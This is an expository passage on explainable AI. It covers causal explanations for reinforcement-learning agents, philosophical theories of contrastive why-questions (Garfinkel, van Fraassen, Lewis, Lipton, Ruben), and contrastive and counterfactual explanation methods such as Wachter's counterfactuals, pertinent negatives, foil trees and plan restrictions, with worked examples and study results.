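Scores can also miss the causes inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate patterns. It compared the SHAP scores with the features' measured causal effects, and the two rankings did not match. The test covered one model, one layer and one task.

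### A causal graph for a game-playing agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first attempts to turn this theory into software. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents in the paper were model-free, meaning they learned what to do in each state without learning how the environment works. The main example was an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables.

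The method has three steps.

1. **A person draws a graph.** The nodes are variables such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks, the agent's own units, and enemy units and buildings destroyed. An arrow from one to another carries the name of an action. Workers lead to supply depots, for example, only through the action of building a depot.
2. **The software learns the equations.** It saves what happened after each of the agent's moves and fits a regression for each arrow. A move that built a depot updates only the equation for depots.
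3. **The software reads an answer off the graph.** For "why did you do that?", it follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward. It keeps the start and end of the chain and leaves out the middle, so as not to overwhelm the user.

Answering a why-not question requires two causal chains, one for the action taken and one for the alternative. In the worked example, the agent has built a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot and would have built barracks if it had three, according to the equations. The software keeps only the differences between the two cases and answers that it was more desirable to build a depot, and so have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer doesn't mention that depots help the agent produce an army, so a user who doesn't know the game may not find it very helpful.

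The graph also has the same ambiguity as the feature scores. It represents causes in the game, but a model-free agent chose its action without using any such causal chain. An answer based on the graph shows why building a depot was sensible, which comes close to what Miller calls a justification. Madumal and colleagues did test whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but at most 56.9% of the time for a simulated walker whose actions vary continuously.

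The user study had 120 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split evenly into four groups. One group saw only video of the game. Another also got explanations from an older method, of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The other two got causal explanations, in either a standard or a more detailed version. Participants watched five clips and could ask why or why not about any action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

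| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Older method | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Participants given the standard causal explanations made better predictions than those given video alone (p = 0.006) or the older method (p = 0.034). Scores for the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group's. The gain over video alone was a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Participants also rated the standard explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's, but not easier to understand. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

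The comparison doesn't cleanly test causes against statistics, because the older method also gave people the likely effects of an action. It left out the connection to a goal, so the study may show that people predict an agent better when they know what it is trying to achieve.

### Graphs learned from data

Madumal and colleagues called the hand-drawn graph a weakness. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) replaced it with a method that learns the arrows from data and can handle continuous actions, although someone still has to supply the variables. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned a causal model alongside its policy in two simple control tasks, and its explanations varied 82% less between similar states than random explanations did. This is a weak test, since a stable explanation can still be wrong.

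Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, found a different problem with tying every arrow to an action. In a strategy game with many units, each type can do only a few things, so such a graph mostly repeats the rules. Viewers can already see on the screen what an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" shows. Their graph connects the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. For every pair, the software estimates how one number affects the change in the other while holding the rest constant, and it draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lie on the same side of zero. One such graph showed that more barracks lead to more ranged units, which reduce the number of enemy heavy units.

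In three of four test environments, these graphs predicted the agent's actions better than a decision tree or a linear model. In a small version of the strategy game MicroRTS, the graphs were right 86.0% of the time and the tree 80.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning. The method also assumes that the chosen variables include everything relevant. That assumption failed for the subscribers, because nobody had measured their need for the product. In MicroRTS, a list of unit counts leaves out the units' positions.

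Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system. They correctly predicted what would happen next in all eight cases when they had the causal graph, and in four of eight when they had SHAP scores and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the graphs were sometimes hard to read. One player saw that two types of unit each reduced the other and thought this was a contradiction, until the experimenter explained that the agent had to choose which to build.

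## Why-questions compare what happened with an alternative

All five features in Miller's arthropod table are causes of the label "Bee", and the definition of a cause doesn't rank them. Several philosophers have argued that the question determines which causes to cite. On their view, someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where P is called the fact and Q the foil, and a good answer cites whatever made the difference between the two.

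### Willie Sutton and the priest

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton supposedly replies that banks are where the money is. Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* calls the line "the quote that never was", but the example works even if he never said it. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) points out that Sutton has explained why he robs banks rather than other places, while the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a good life. Sutton's answer is true and cites a cause, but it doesn't answer the priest's question.

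At about the same time, van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made the alternative part of the definition of a why-question, which consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. Suppose an engineer asks why a conductor in a power station is warped. The topic is that this conductor is warped. The contrast class is the topic together with its alternatives, which might be that other conductors warped or that this one kept its shape. The relevance relation specifies what sort of reason the engineer wants, such as the events that led to the warping or the magnetic field that made it possible.

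A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that everything else in the contrast class is false, and that there is a relevant reason. If a user asks why a program labelled a picture "Fly" rather than "Bee" when the label was "Bee", the user needs a correction before an explanation.

For van Fraassen, a good answer favours the topic over its rivals, but it need not make the topic probable. For example, ten of a thousand possible outcomes might each have a probability of 9.9%. New information then leaves one of the ten at 9% and every other outcome below 0.1%. That outcome is now slightly less likely than before, but far more likely than any alternative.

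The psychologist Denis Hilton similarly argued that in everyday explanation, people explain why a puzzling event happened in one case and not in a contrasting case, often the one they had expected.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always too long to tell in full. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. The explainer can use a foil, an alternative to what happened, to choose which part to give. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also among the causes of his trip, but it would have been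 among the causes of a trip to any of the other cities too, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne.

Lewis's test is therefore to look for something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil, had the foil happened. Lipton gives a counterexample in *Making a Difference*. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would still have caused his trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes the test. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

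Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, sets two requirements for explaining why P rather than Q. The explanation must cite something that helped cause P, and nothing corresponding to it may appear in the causal history of not-Q. In the example, P is Lewis's going to Monash, not-Q is his not going to Oxford, and the event corresponding to Monash's invitation is an invitation from Oxford. Monash's invitation therefore explains the choice if Oxford didn't invite him, but not if it did.

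Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the reasoning behind a controlled experiment. An experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the cause among the differences. Similarly, if only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis (a late complication of the disease) and Jones did not. If both men had it, the explanation has to cite another difference between them.

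### "Sufficiency on the cheap"

Lipton argued that "why P rather than Q?" can be easier to answer than "why P?", even though it mentions an extra event. In an example that Gijsbers discusses, Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it leaves out why he went to the theatre at all. An answer to the contrastive question can omit that reason, since it would have been the same for either play.

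Hempel's deductive model requires an explanation to list all the laws and facts needed to deduce the event, which hardly anyone could do even for something as ordinary as Lewis's trip. A contrastive answer is easier to give because it takes for granted everything the two cases share and cites only the difference that led to one outcome rather than the other. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". The explainer does not even need to know the shared causes.

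A foil also makes the question more definite. Asking why there was a famine in India is roughly asking what would have been different beforehand if there had been no famine. Many things could have been different. It might have rained, or the government might have stored more food. If someone asks why the famine came this year rather than in other years, the lack of stores stays fixed, so the answer is the drought. If they ask why it struck India rather than other countries with the same drought, the answer is the lack of stores.

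A contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete one, even when both are available. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete deductive explanation. Many of the causes it lists also keep the engine running, so removing one of them might only stop the car. If God explained only what makes the smoking car different from one that runs properly, Lipton would have a much better chance of finding the part that needs fixing.

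In other cases, contrastive questions can be harder to answer. Heat explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. A typical deductive explanation would assume that the glass held. Some contrastive questions have no answer. Lewis thought that we can explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but can never explain why a chance process gave one result rather than another, because the other result would have had the same history.

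Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, which can make it hard to explain why they produced one output rather than another. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates. If a user asks why it wrote "large" rather than "big", the probabilities may explain why both words were likely, but not why the model picked "large". The choice technically has a cause, because software calculates its random numbers, but the number itself would mean nothing to the user.

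### The bee and its foils

If a user asks only why Miller's program labelled a picture "Bee", any of the five features could be part of the answer. If the user also names a foil, another label to compare with "Bee", fewer features are relevant, and how many depends on the foil.

| Why a bee rather than ... | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| a fly? | Stinger (yes, not no); wings (4, not 2) |
| a beetle? | Stinger (yes, not no); eyes (5, not 2); wings (4, not 2) |
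| a spider? | All five |

An explanation of why the animal is a bee rather than a fly can omit the legs and both facts about the eyes, because bees and flies share them. If the alternative is a beetle, the explanation must also include the number of eyes, and if it is a spider, nothing can be omitted. Contrast shortens an explanation most when the foil is close to the fact. People probably need explanations most in those cases, since few would mistake a bee for a spider.

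The label changes to "Fly" only if both the stinger and the wings change. An animal with every feature of a bee except the stinger matches no row of the table, so the program would output "Unknown". "Because it has a stinger" is therefore a true but incomplete answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?", and it could lead a user to think, wrongly, that a bee without a stinger would count as a fly.

### Miller's two contrastive questions

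Miller's companion paper on why-questions turns Lipton's idea into a formal definition. It uses the structural models of Halpern and Pearl. He separates two questions that are easy to run together:

- **An alternative outcome in the same situation.** Why did the program label this picture "Bee" rather than "Fly"? The program gave one label, and the other is hypothetical.
- **A different outcome in another situation.** Why did it label this picture "Bee" but that one "Fly"? The program gave both labels.

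The answer to either question is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is a set of variables and x and y are their values in the cases of the fact and the foil, respectively. For the first question, the pair is a contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" if it meets five conditions, given here in words.

1. The values x are at least part of a cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. Some change to the model's variables would make Q happen, and the values y would then be at least part of its cause.
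4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
5. X leaves out no variable that could be added without breaking one of the other conditions.

For the bee and the fly, X is the stinger and the number of wings. Its values x are "yes" and 4 for the bee, and its values y are "no" and 2 for the fly. The stinger and the four wings helped cause the label "Bee", and the program did not output "Fly". If we remove the stinger and set the wings to 2, the program outputs "Fly", partly because of those new values. The number of legs (6) and the two facts about the eyes fail the fourth condition because they are the same for both insects.

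The definition for two situations is simpler because it involves no imagined alternative. The values x must be part of a cause of P in the first situation, and the values y must be part of a cause of Q in the second. The last two conditions stay the same.

This fills a gap Lipton left. He admitted he had no principled account of which absent event "corresponds" to a cause. If the question is about Oxford, for example, Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis doesn't count. Lipton also saw that his condition worked smoothly only for comparing two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones, and had trouble with the single column of mercury that rose rather than fell. In a structural model, the counterpart of a cause is another value of the same variable, so a rise in temperature corresponds to a fall, even if the temperature never fell.

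How well the solution works depends on the variables. It works for the table because "number of wings" means the same thing for every animal. An image classifier's variables are pixels, and the top left pixel in one photograph has no particular relation to the top left pixel in another. Comparing two photographs could therefore return thousands of differences that mean nothing to a user, and the fifth condition requires all of them.

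The two questions have the same answer in the table because each label has exactly one row. With most real models, the answers can differ. A bank's model would approve thousands of different applications. If a rejected applicant asks why it rejected her rather than approved her, there could be many correct answers, depending on which approved application hers is compared with. If she asks why it rejected her but approved her neighbour, her application is compared only with the neighbour's.

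Two actual cases can differ in ways that do not explain their different outcomes. The blog post *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022) gives the example of a philosopher who asks why his friend bought a house and he did not. She has a well-paid job and he doesn't, and her shoes are black while his are red. Only the job explains the purchase, because she would still have bought the house if her shoes had been red. Miller's definition excludes the shoes by requiring each value to be part of a cause. A program that only listed the differences between two loan applications would include any irrelevant ones.

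### Whether every why-question has a foil

Some philosophers hold that all explanation is contrastive. Khalifa, who describes himself as a "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", points out that we need one explanation for why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry, and a very different one for why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. But examples like this one, or Sutton's, can't prove that every explanation is contrastive.

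David-Hillel Ruben doubted both the general claim and the need for a new theory to handle contrasts. He analysed "P rather than Q" as "P happened, and its happening kept Q from happening", so that traditional theories of explanation can deal with each half. Dennis Temple and John Carroll proposed the even simpler approach of explaining why P happened and why Q did not.

Lipton objects that the fact need not have ruled out the foil. For example, Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it. Ruben later allowed connections other than prevention, but this does not help with the theatre example. On Ruben's analysis and on Temple and Carroll's, explaining "P rather than Q" includes explaining P, so it can never be easier than explaining P alone. Carroll replies that Lipton's taste for contemporary plays does explain why he went to see *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a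 man who keeps stabbing his own hand and says he does it because putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This might explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Christopher Hitchcock has a better account of contrast, in which explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking it as given that either P or Q happened. If we already know that the animal is a bee or a fly, we learn nothing more from its six legs, since both insects have six, but we do learn something from its stinger. This account gives the right answer for the table and keeps the contrastive question easy to answer, without treating contrast as fundamental. Ruben's own analysis fails, but he seems right that an older kind of theory could accommodate contrasts.

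Another objection is that some why-questions have no foil. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick give the example of someone who asks why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is every other colour. If the asker rejects that too and wants to know only why there is a green flame here, the only foil left is that there might not have been one. Ruben calls this "rather than not" a "tedious pleonasm", because it adds nothing to the plain question. The arthropod table supports his point. The answer to why the picture is a bee rather than not a bee includes all five features, because changing any one of them would change the label.

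Gijsbers thinks that the two sides can agree. A plain why-question is a request for everything that made a difference to the event, which nobody ever gives in full, and each contrastive question is a request for part of it. If a colleague falls past your third-floor window, the event is sufficiently caused by his falling past the fifth floor a second earlier with nothing there to stop him. Knowing this leaves you as puzzled as before, because you wanted to know why he wasn't safely inside. Gijsbers argues that the only remaining dispute is whether to reserve the word "explanation" for the parts or for the whole.

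He adds that contrastive questions have no complete answers either. The colleague jumped, but he was also suicidal, had never seen a psychiatrist about it, and distrusted doctors because they had once amputated the wrong leg. Each of these made a difference to whether he fell or stayed inside. So a foil reduces the number of candidate causes, but not always to one or two.

For XAI, it is enough that users often have a particular alternative in mind and that the right answer changes with the alternative. Both claims are weaker than the claim that every explanation is contrastive. The second follows from the examples, and Ruben's objections don't refute it. The first is about users, and philosophers' examples cannot establish how often it holds. An engineer who checks a classifier before release may have no alternative in mind and want to see everything the label depends on. The equal Shapley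 scores are a reasonable answer to her question, but a poor one for somebody who thought the bee was a fly.

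## Explanation methods that answer "why this rather than that?"

A feature attribution method needs only a model and an input, but a method that answers contrastive questions also needs a foil (the "that" in "why this rather than that?"), which someone has to supply. AI researchers worked on such questions long before Miller's review. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could ask "Why didn't you do X?" Miller mentions this and later examples, including a debugging tool for BDI agents (software with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions). He notes, however, that few systems computed the difference between the fact and the foil. A system that instead explains both in full gives a longer answer and leaves the user to find the difference.

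### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which can help people affected by an automated decision understand it, contest it or get a different one next time. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. This explanation doesn't require her to understand the model or the bank to disclose how it works.

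To find such a statement, software keeps the trained model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the new input x′, y′ is the target output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original. λ sets the weight of the first term. The software repeatedly solves the problem and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

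Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale and makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot.

Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts twice her debts in thousands, and approves any score of at least 25. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 10. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debts. The search then gives these results:

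| λ | Income in the new input | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £40,000 | £10,000 | 20 |
| 0.1 | £44,500 | £10,000 | 24.5 |
| 1 | £44,950 | £10,000 | 24.95 |

As λ grows, the income approaches £45,000, which is exactly enough for approval. This input's distance from the original is 15/10 = 1.5. The applicant could also reach 25 by cutting her debts to £2,500, but that input's distance is 7.5/3 = 2.5, so the search selects the higher income.

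This measure adds up absolute differences, which tends to produce explanations that change few features. If the bank squared the scaled differences before adding them, the closest solution would be about £11,000 more income and £2,000 less debt. The choice of distance measure therefore affects which explanation the applicant gets, even though the model and the decision are the same.

### Contrastive and hypothetical questions

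"Why did you reject me rather than approve me?" is about a decision the bank has made, while "What would happen if I earned £45,000?" is about an input that nobody has submitted. A counterfactual explanation reverses the second question by starting from a different output and looking for an input that would produce it. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which give the reason the fact (the rejection) occurred and the foil (approval) did not, from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have brought the foil about.

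For a loan, the difference hardly matters, because approval is the only alternative to rejection and the same two incomes answer both questions. It matters more when there are several possible outputs. In Miller's arthropod table, removing a bee's stinger is enough to change the label to "Unknown". This counterfactual is correct, but it doesn't help someone who thought the bee was a fly. The search returns both the stinger and the wings only if someone sets the target to "Fly".

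Wachter and colleagues derived their method from the philosophical theory of knowledge, not from research on how people explain things. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this into the idea that a fact explains a belief if the person would not hold the belief without that fact. They also borrowed the "closest possible world" from philosophers' work on counterfactuals, and cited Miller's review only in a footnote. In 2019, in the paper that compared XAI methods to scientific models, the same three researchers (Mittelstadt and colleagues) presented the method as a way to compute contrastive explanations. They used Miller's review to argue for it, but the objective was the same.

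The approach also had a forerunner in machine learning, a method by David Martens and Foster Provost that finds which words to remove from a web page so that a classifier no longer labels it pornographic.

### Where counterfactual explanations break down

A decision can have many equally close counterfactuals. If debts varied more among the bank's applicants, with a median absolute deviation of £5,000, cutting debt by £7,500 would also give a distance of 1.5. Earning £5,000 more and owing £5,000 less would give the same distance, as would any other combination of the two that brings the score to exactly 25. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but someone still has to choose which ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that the counterfactual a person receives may not be relevant to them, and that a malicious explainer could choose explanations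 that discourage people from contesting a decision.

Some counterfactuals alter features that people cannot change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The explanation for one Black student was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28. The student cannot use this as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not show that the prediction was independent of race.

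The search can also return impossible inputs. The law school data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first version of the search gave students values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two real values, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. They solved this by rescaling the distance. Keane and colleagues give a similar example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which makes no sense even though it is very close to a house with two rooms.

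Impossible inputs are harder to detect when each value is possible on its own. Searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same as searching for an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough for the classifier to label it differently. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images. Keane and colleagues show the same problem in a recording of brain activity. Wachter and colleagues' method produced a counterfactual at a distance of 3.88 from the original, but it contained a spike unlike anything in the data. The nearest real recording with the other label was at a distance of 38.29. For some methods, up to 36% of counterfactuals fell outside the range of realistic data.

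Later methods search only realistic inputs or return a real case from the data. A real case is always possible, and using one turns the question into Miller's comparison of two actual situations. But the nearest real case can differ greatly from the case being explained, as the brain recordings show.

A counterfactual with realistic values may still be bad advice, because the search usually treats features as independent. An applicant who takes a new job to earn £45,000 may lose her record of long employment, and a model that uses both features could reject her again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that one could calculate changes in income and career together. They also defend treating features as independent, since an accurate causal model is difficult to build and people don't need one to check their records for errors using counterfactuals.

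All these methods need a measure of closeness. As of 2021, Keane and colleagues knew of no study that had tested which measure best matches people's own sense of closeness. In one series of experiments, people preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes to those with one, which is some evidence that changing as few features as possible is not ideal. Wachter and colleagues offered their measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

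### Pertinent positives and negatives

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what a patient does not have. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) points to flu. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call the symptoms that are enough for the diagnosis pertinent positives, and those that have to be absent pertinent negatives. Given a neural network and one input, their method finds both sets of features.

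To find the pertinent negatives, the software searches for a small addition δ to the input x that would change the label. It minimises

c·L(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

L is low when some other label scores higher than the original. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalizes unrealistic additions. The software finds the pertinent positives by looking instead for a small part of the input that gets the same label on its own.

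For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. Neither LIME nor the other method in the comparison identifies such missing lines, because both score the pixels that are there.

The software chooses the foil itself, picking whichever other label takes the smallest addition to reach, and this may not be the one the user had in mind. In a test on company invoices, a network had classified one invoice as medium risk. High risk took a smaller addition to reach than low risk, so the software reported what would have made the invoice high risk. A supplier who wanted to know why the invoice was not low risk would not have found out.

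Experts judged the explanations of 45 invoices. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of the other method's, a difference of one or two invoices. They also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Neither LIME nor the other method had anything comparable to pertinent negatives.

Like LIME, the method needs a definition of "absent", which is easy to give for a white digit on a black background but not for someone's age. Pertinent negatives are also limited to additions. They can explain why a fly is not a bee, since adding a stinger and two wings would make it one, but not why a bee is not a fly, which would require removing those parts.

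Although Dhurandhar and colleagues call their explanations contrastive, they cite no philosophical or psychological research on contrastive explanation. Their source for the idea of pertinent negatives is an article in *Medical Daily*.

### Foil trees

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a feature can have the same importance rank for the fact and the foil and still play a completely different role in each, so comparing two lists of feature scores may not answer a contrastive question. Income, for example, might be the most important feature for both approving and rejecting loans. The paper's method uses a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features in which each path ends in a label, called a leaf.

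1. **Choose the fact and the foil.** The fact is the model's output. The user can name the foil, and otherwise the software uses the second most likely label.
2. **Collect similar inputs.** The software generates them or takes them from existing data, and labels each one with the model's own output.
3. **Train a small tree.** The tree learns to separate the foil from all other labels, and inputs closer to the original count for more.
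4. **Find two leaves.** One is the leaf where the original input ends up. The other is the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, measured by the number of questions between them.
5. **Report the difference.** The software drops the conditions that the two paths share, merges those that concern the same feature, and states what the foil would have required.

Van der Waa and colleagues apply the contrastive thesis directly. They start from the observation that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, cite the 2017 workshop paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, and use the contrast to decide what to leave out of an explanation.

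Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of model and three datasets with between 4 and 13 features. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. The researchers used length as a stand-in for ease of understanding and left tests with users for later. The trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so an explanation can sometimes describe the tree and not the model. For three of the four models of diabetes risk, the tree sometimes showed no difference between the fact and the foil, and the explanation was empty.

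Their worked example shows why brevity is not enough. A model labels a flower "Setosa", and the user asks why it isn't "Versicolor". The software answers that a Versicolor should have petals no more than 0.8 cm wide and sepals more than 3.3 cm wide. In this well-known dataset, however, Setosa has the narrow petals, and every Versicolor has petals at least 1 cm wide. The example swaps the two species, probably through a slip in writing it up, but a user who didn't know the flowers would have no reason to doubt the answer.

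A short tree can also leave out part of the difference. If the software trained one only on the four animals in Miller's table, the tree could separate bees from flies by their wings without using the stinger. The nearest leaf may also cover only a few unusual cases. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest looking for a more accurate leaf further away, though this makes the explanation longer.

### Forcing a planner to try the alternative

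An automated planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When a user asks why it chose one action rather than another, it can make a new plan that includes the user's alternative, which a classifier can't do. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues built a system that does this, described in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). They cite Miller, Lewis and Garfinkel to justify treating users' questions as contrastive.

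The user asks a question about a plan, such as why it includes a certain action. The system turns the foil into a constraint, in this case that the plan must not contain the action, and adds it to the problem. The same planner then solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the two plans. If the new plan raises another question, the user can add a further constraint and repeat the process.

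In their example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. The original plan takes about 20 units of time. Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 through shelves 4 and 5, and the user wonders why it goes from 4 to 5. The system forbids that move and makes a new plan. Going round the ring in the other direction would take Jerry 16 units of travel time instead of 9. Because the original plan was the fastest possible, the new one cannot be faster.

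Here the user supplies the foil and does not need a complete alternative plan. But the user and the planner must share a vocabulary, since the system can add only constraints that it can express in terms of the planner's actions and objects. The comparison also doesn't show how the planner searched. Planners do not always find the best plan, or any plan at all, so the result may be poor even if the user's idea was good.

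Krarup and colleagues also collected evidence on whether people ask contrastive questions. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about plans in three videos, and the researchers classed 151 (90%) as contrastive. However, 75 of the 151 took the form "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", and Ruben thought that "rather than not" added nothing to a plain why-question. The other 76 concerned a more definite alternative, such as a different action, a different order or an action missing from the plan. The study therefore supports the claim that users often have a particular alternative in mind, but less strongly than one might infer from the 90% figure. Even "rather than not" is a useful foil for a planner, because the planner can remove the action and show what follows.

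### Why a language model chose one word rather than another

Natural language processing researchers took up contrastive explanation later. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) noted that the field seldom discussed it, and that it is hard to decide which other label should be the foil for a classifier's output.

In 2021 Alon Jacovi and colleagues published a contrastive method for text classifiers. The user or researcher chooses two labels, and the software removes whatever does not help distinguish them from the model's internal representation of the text. It then measures which parts of the text affect what is left.

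The same reasoning applies to language models, which score every word in their vocabulary on how well it would continue a text. An ordinary attribution method explains the score of one word, while a contrastive method explains the difference between the scores of two. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and we test the effect of "keys" by replacing it with "key".

| Possible next word | Score after "The keys to the cabinet" | Score after "The key to the cabinet" |
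|---|---|---|
| are | 9 | 5 |
| is | 6 | 8 |
| were | 8 | 4 |

The score for "are" falls by 4, so an ordinary method marks "keys" as important, whatever the user wanted to know. The contrastive answer depends on the foil. The lead of "are" over "is" goes from 3 to −3, so "keys" explains why the model wrote "are" rather than "is", but the lead of "are" over "were" is 1 in both cases, so "keys" does not explain why the model used the present tense.

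A classifier may choose between only a few labels, but a language model chooses between tens of thousands of words, most of which would make pointless foils. The second most likely word is an easy default, but it may be a synonym. Users also tend to ask about whole answers. If someone asks why a model recommended surgery, the foil could be a different treatment, no treatment or a refusal to give medical advice, and the model could have worded each of these in many ways.

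## Working out which alternative a questioner has in mind

Suppose Sally opens the window of a hot room and a friend asks why. The friend may have expected Sally to leave it shut, to turn on the air conditioning instead, or to let Frank open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for a friend who expected a shut window. It doesn't help one who expected the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for doing either, as Miller points out about a similar example.

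People seldom state the foil when they ask why. Miller writes that listeners are good at inferring it from language and tone, but he expects this to be hard for software. Reading every question as "why P rather than not P?" would avoid the problem, but the answer would have to include all the causes of P.

### Kinds of contrast

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, used foils to bring order to the many psychological theories of how people explain behaviour. He argued that these theories share the same reasoning but address questions with different contrasts. One explains why an event happened rather than not happening, for example, while a theory of responsibility explains why someone did one thing rather than what he should have done. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose scheme Miller adopts, sort contrasts by whether the foil involves another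 property of the same object, another object or another time. Applied to a loan, the two lists give these questions:

| The fact is compared with | Listed by | Why did the bank reject my application ... |
|---|---|---|
| The event not happening | Hilton | ... rather than not reject it? |
| The normal case | Hilton | ... when it approves most people with my income? |
| Another choice or property | Both | ... rather than offer me a smaller loan? |
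| A moral or legal ideal | Hilton | ... rather than ignore my age, as it should have? |
| The intended aim | Hilton | ... when I had paid off my debts to get it approved? |
| Another object | Van Bouwel and Weber | ... but approve my neighbour's? |
| Another time | Van Bouwel and Weber | ... but approve the same one last year? |

Counterfactual methods usually compare a decision with a different decision about the same applicant. This does not answer an applicant who wants to know why the bank decided differently about her neighbour, or about her last year, even if the bank's model has only two outputs, so the alternative output is obvious.

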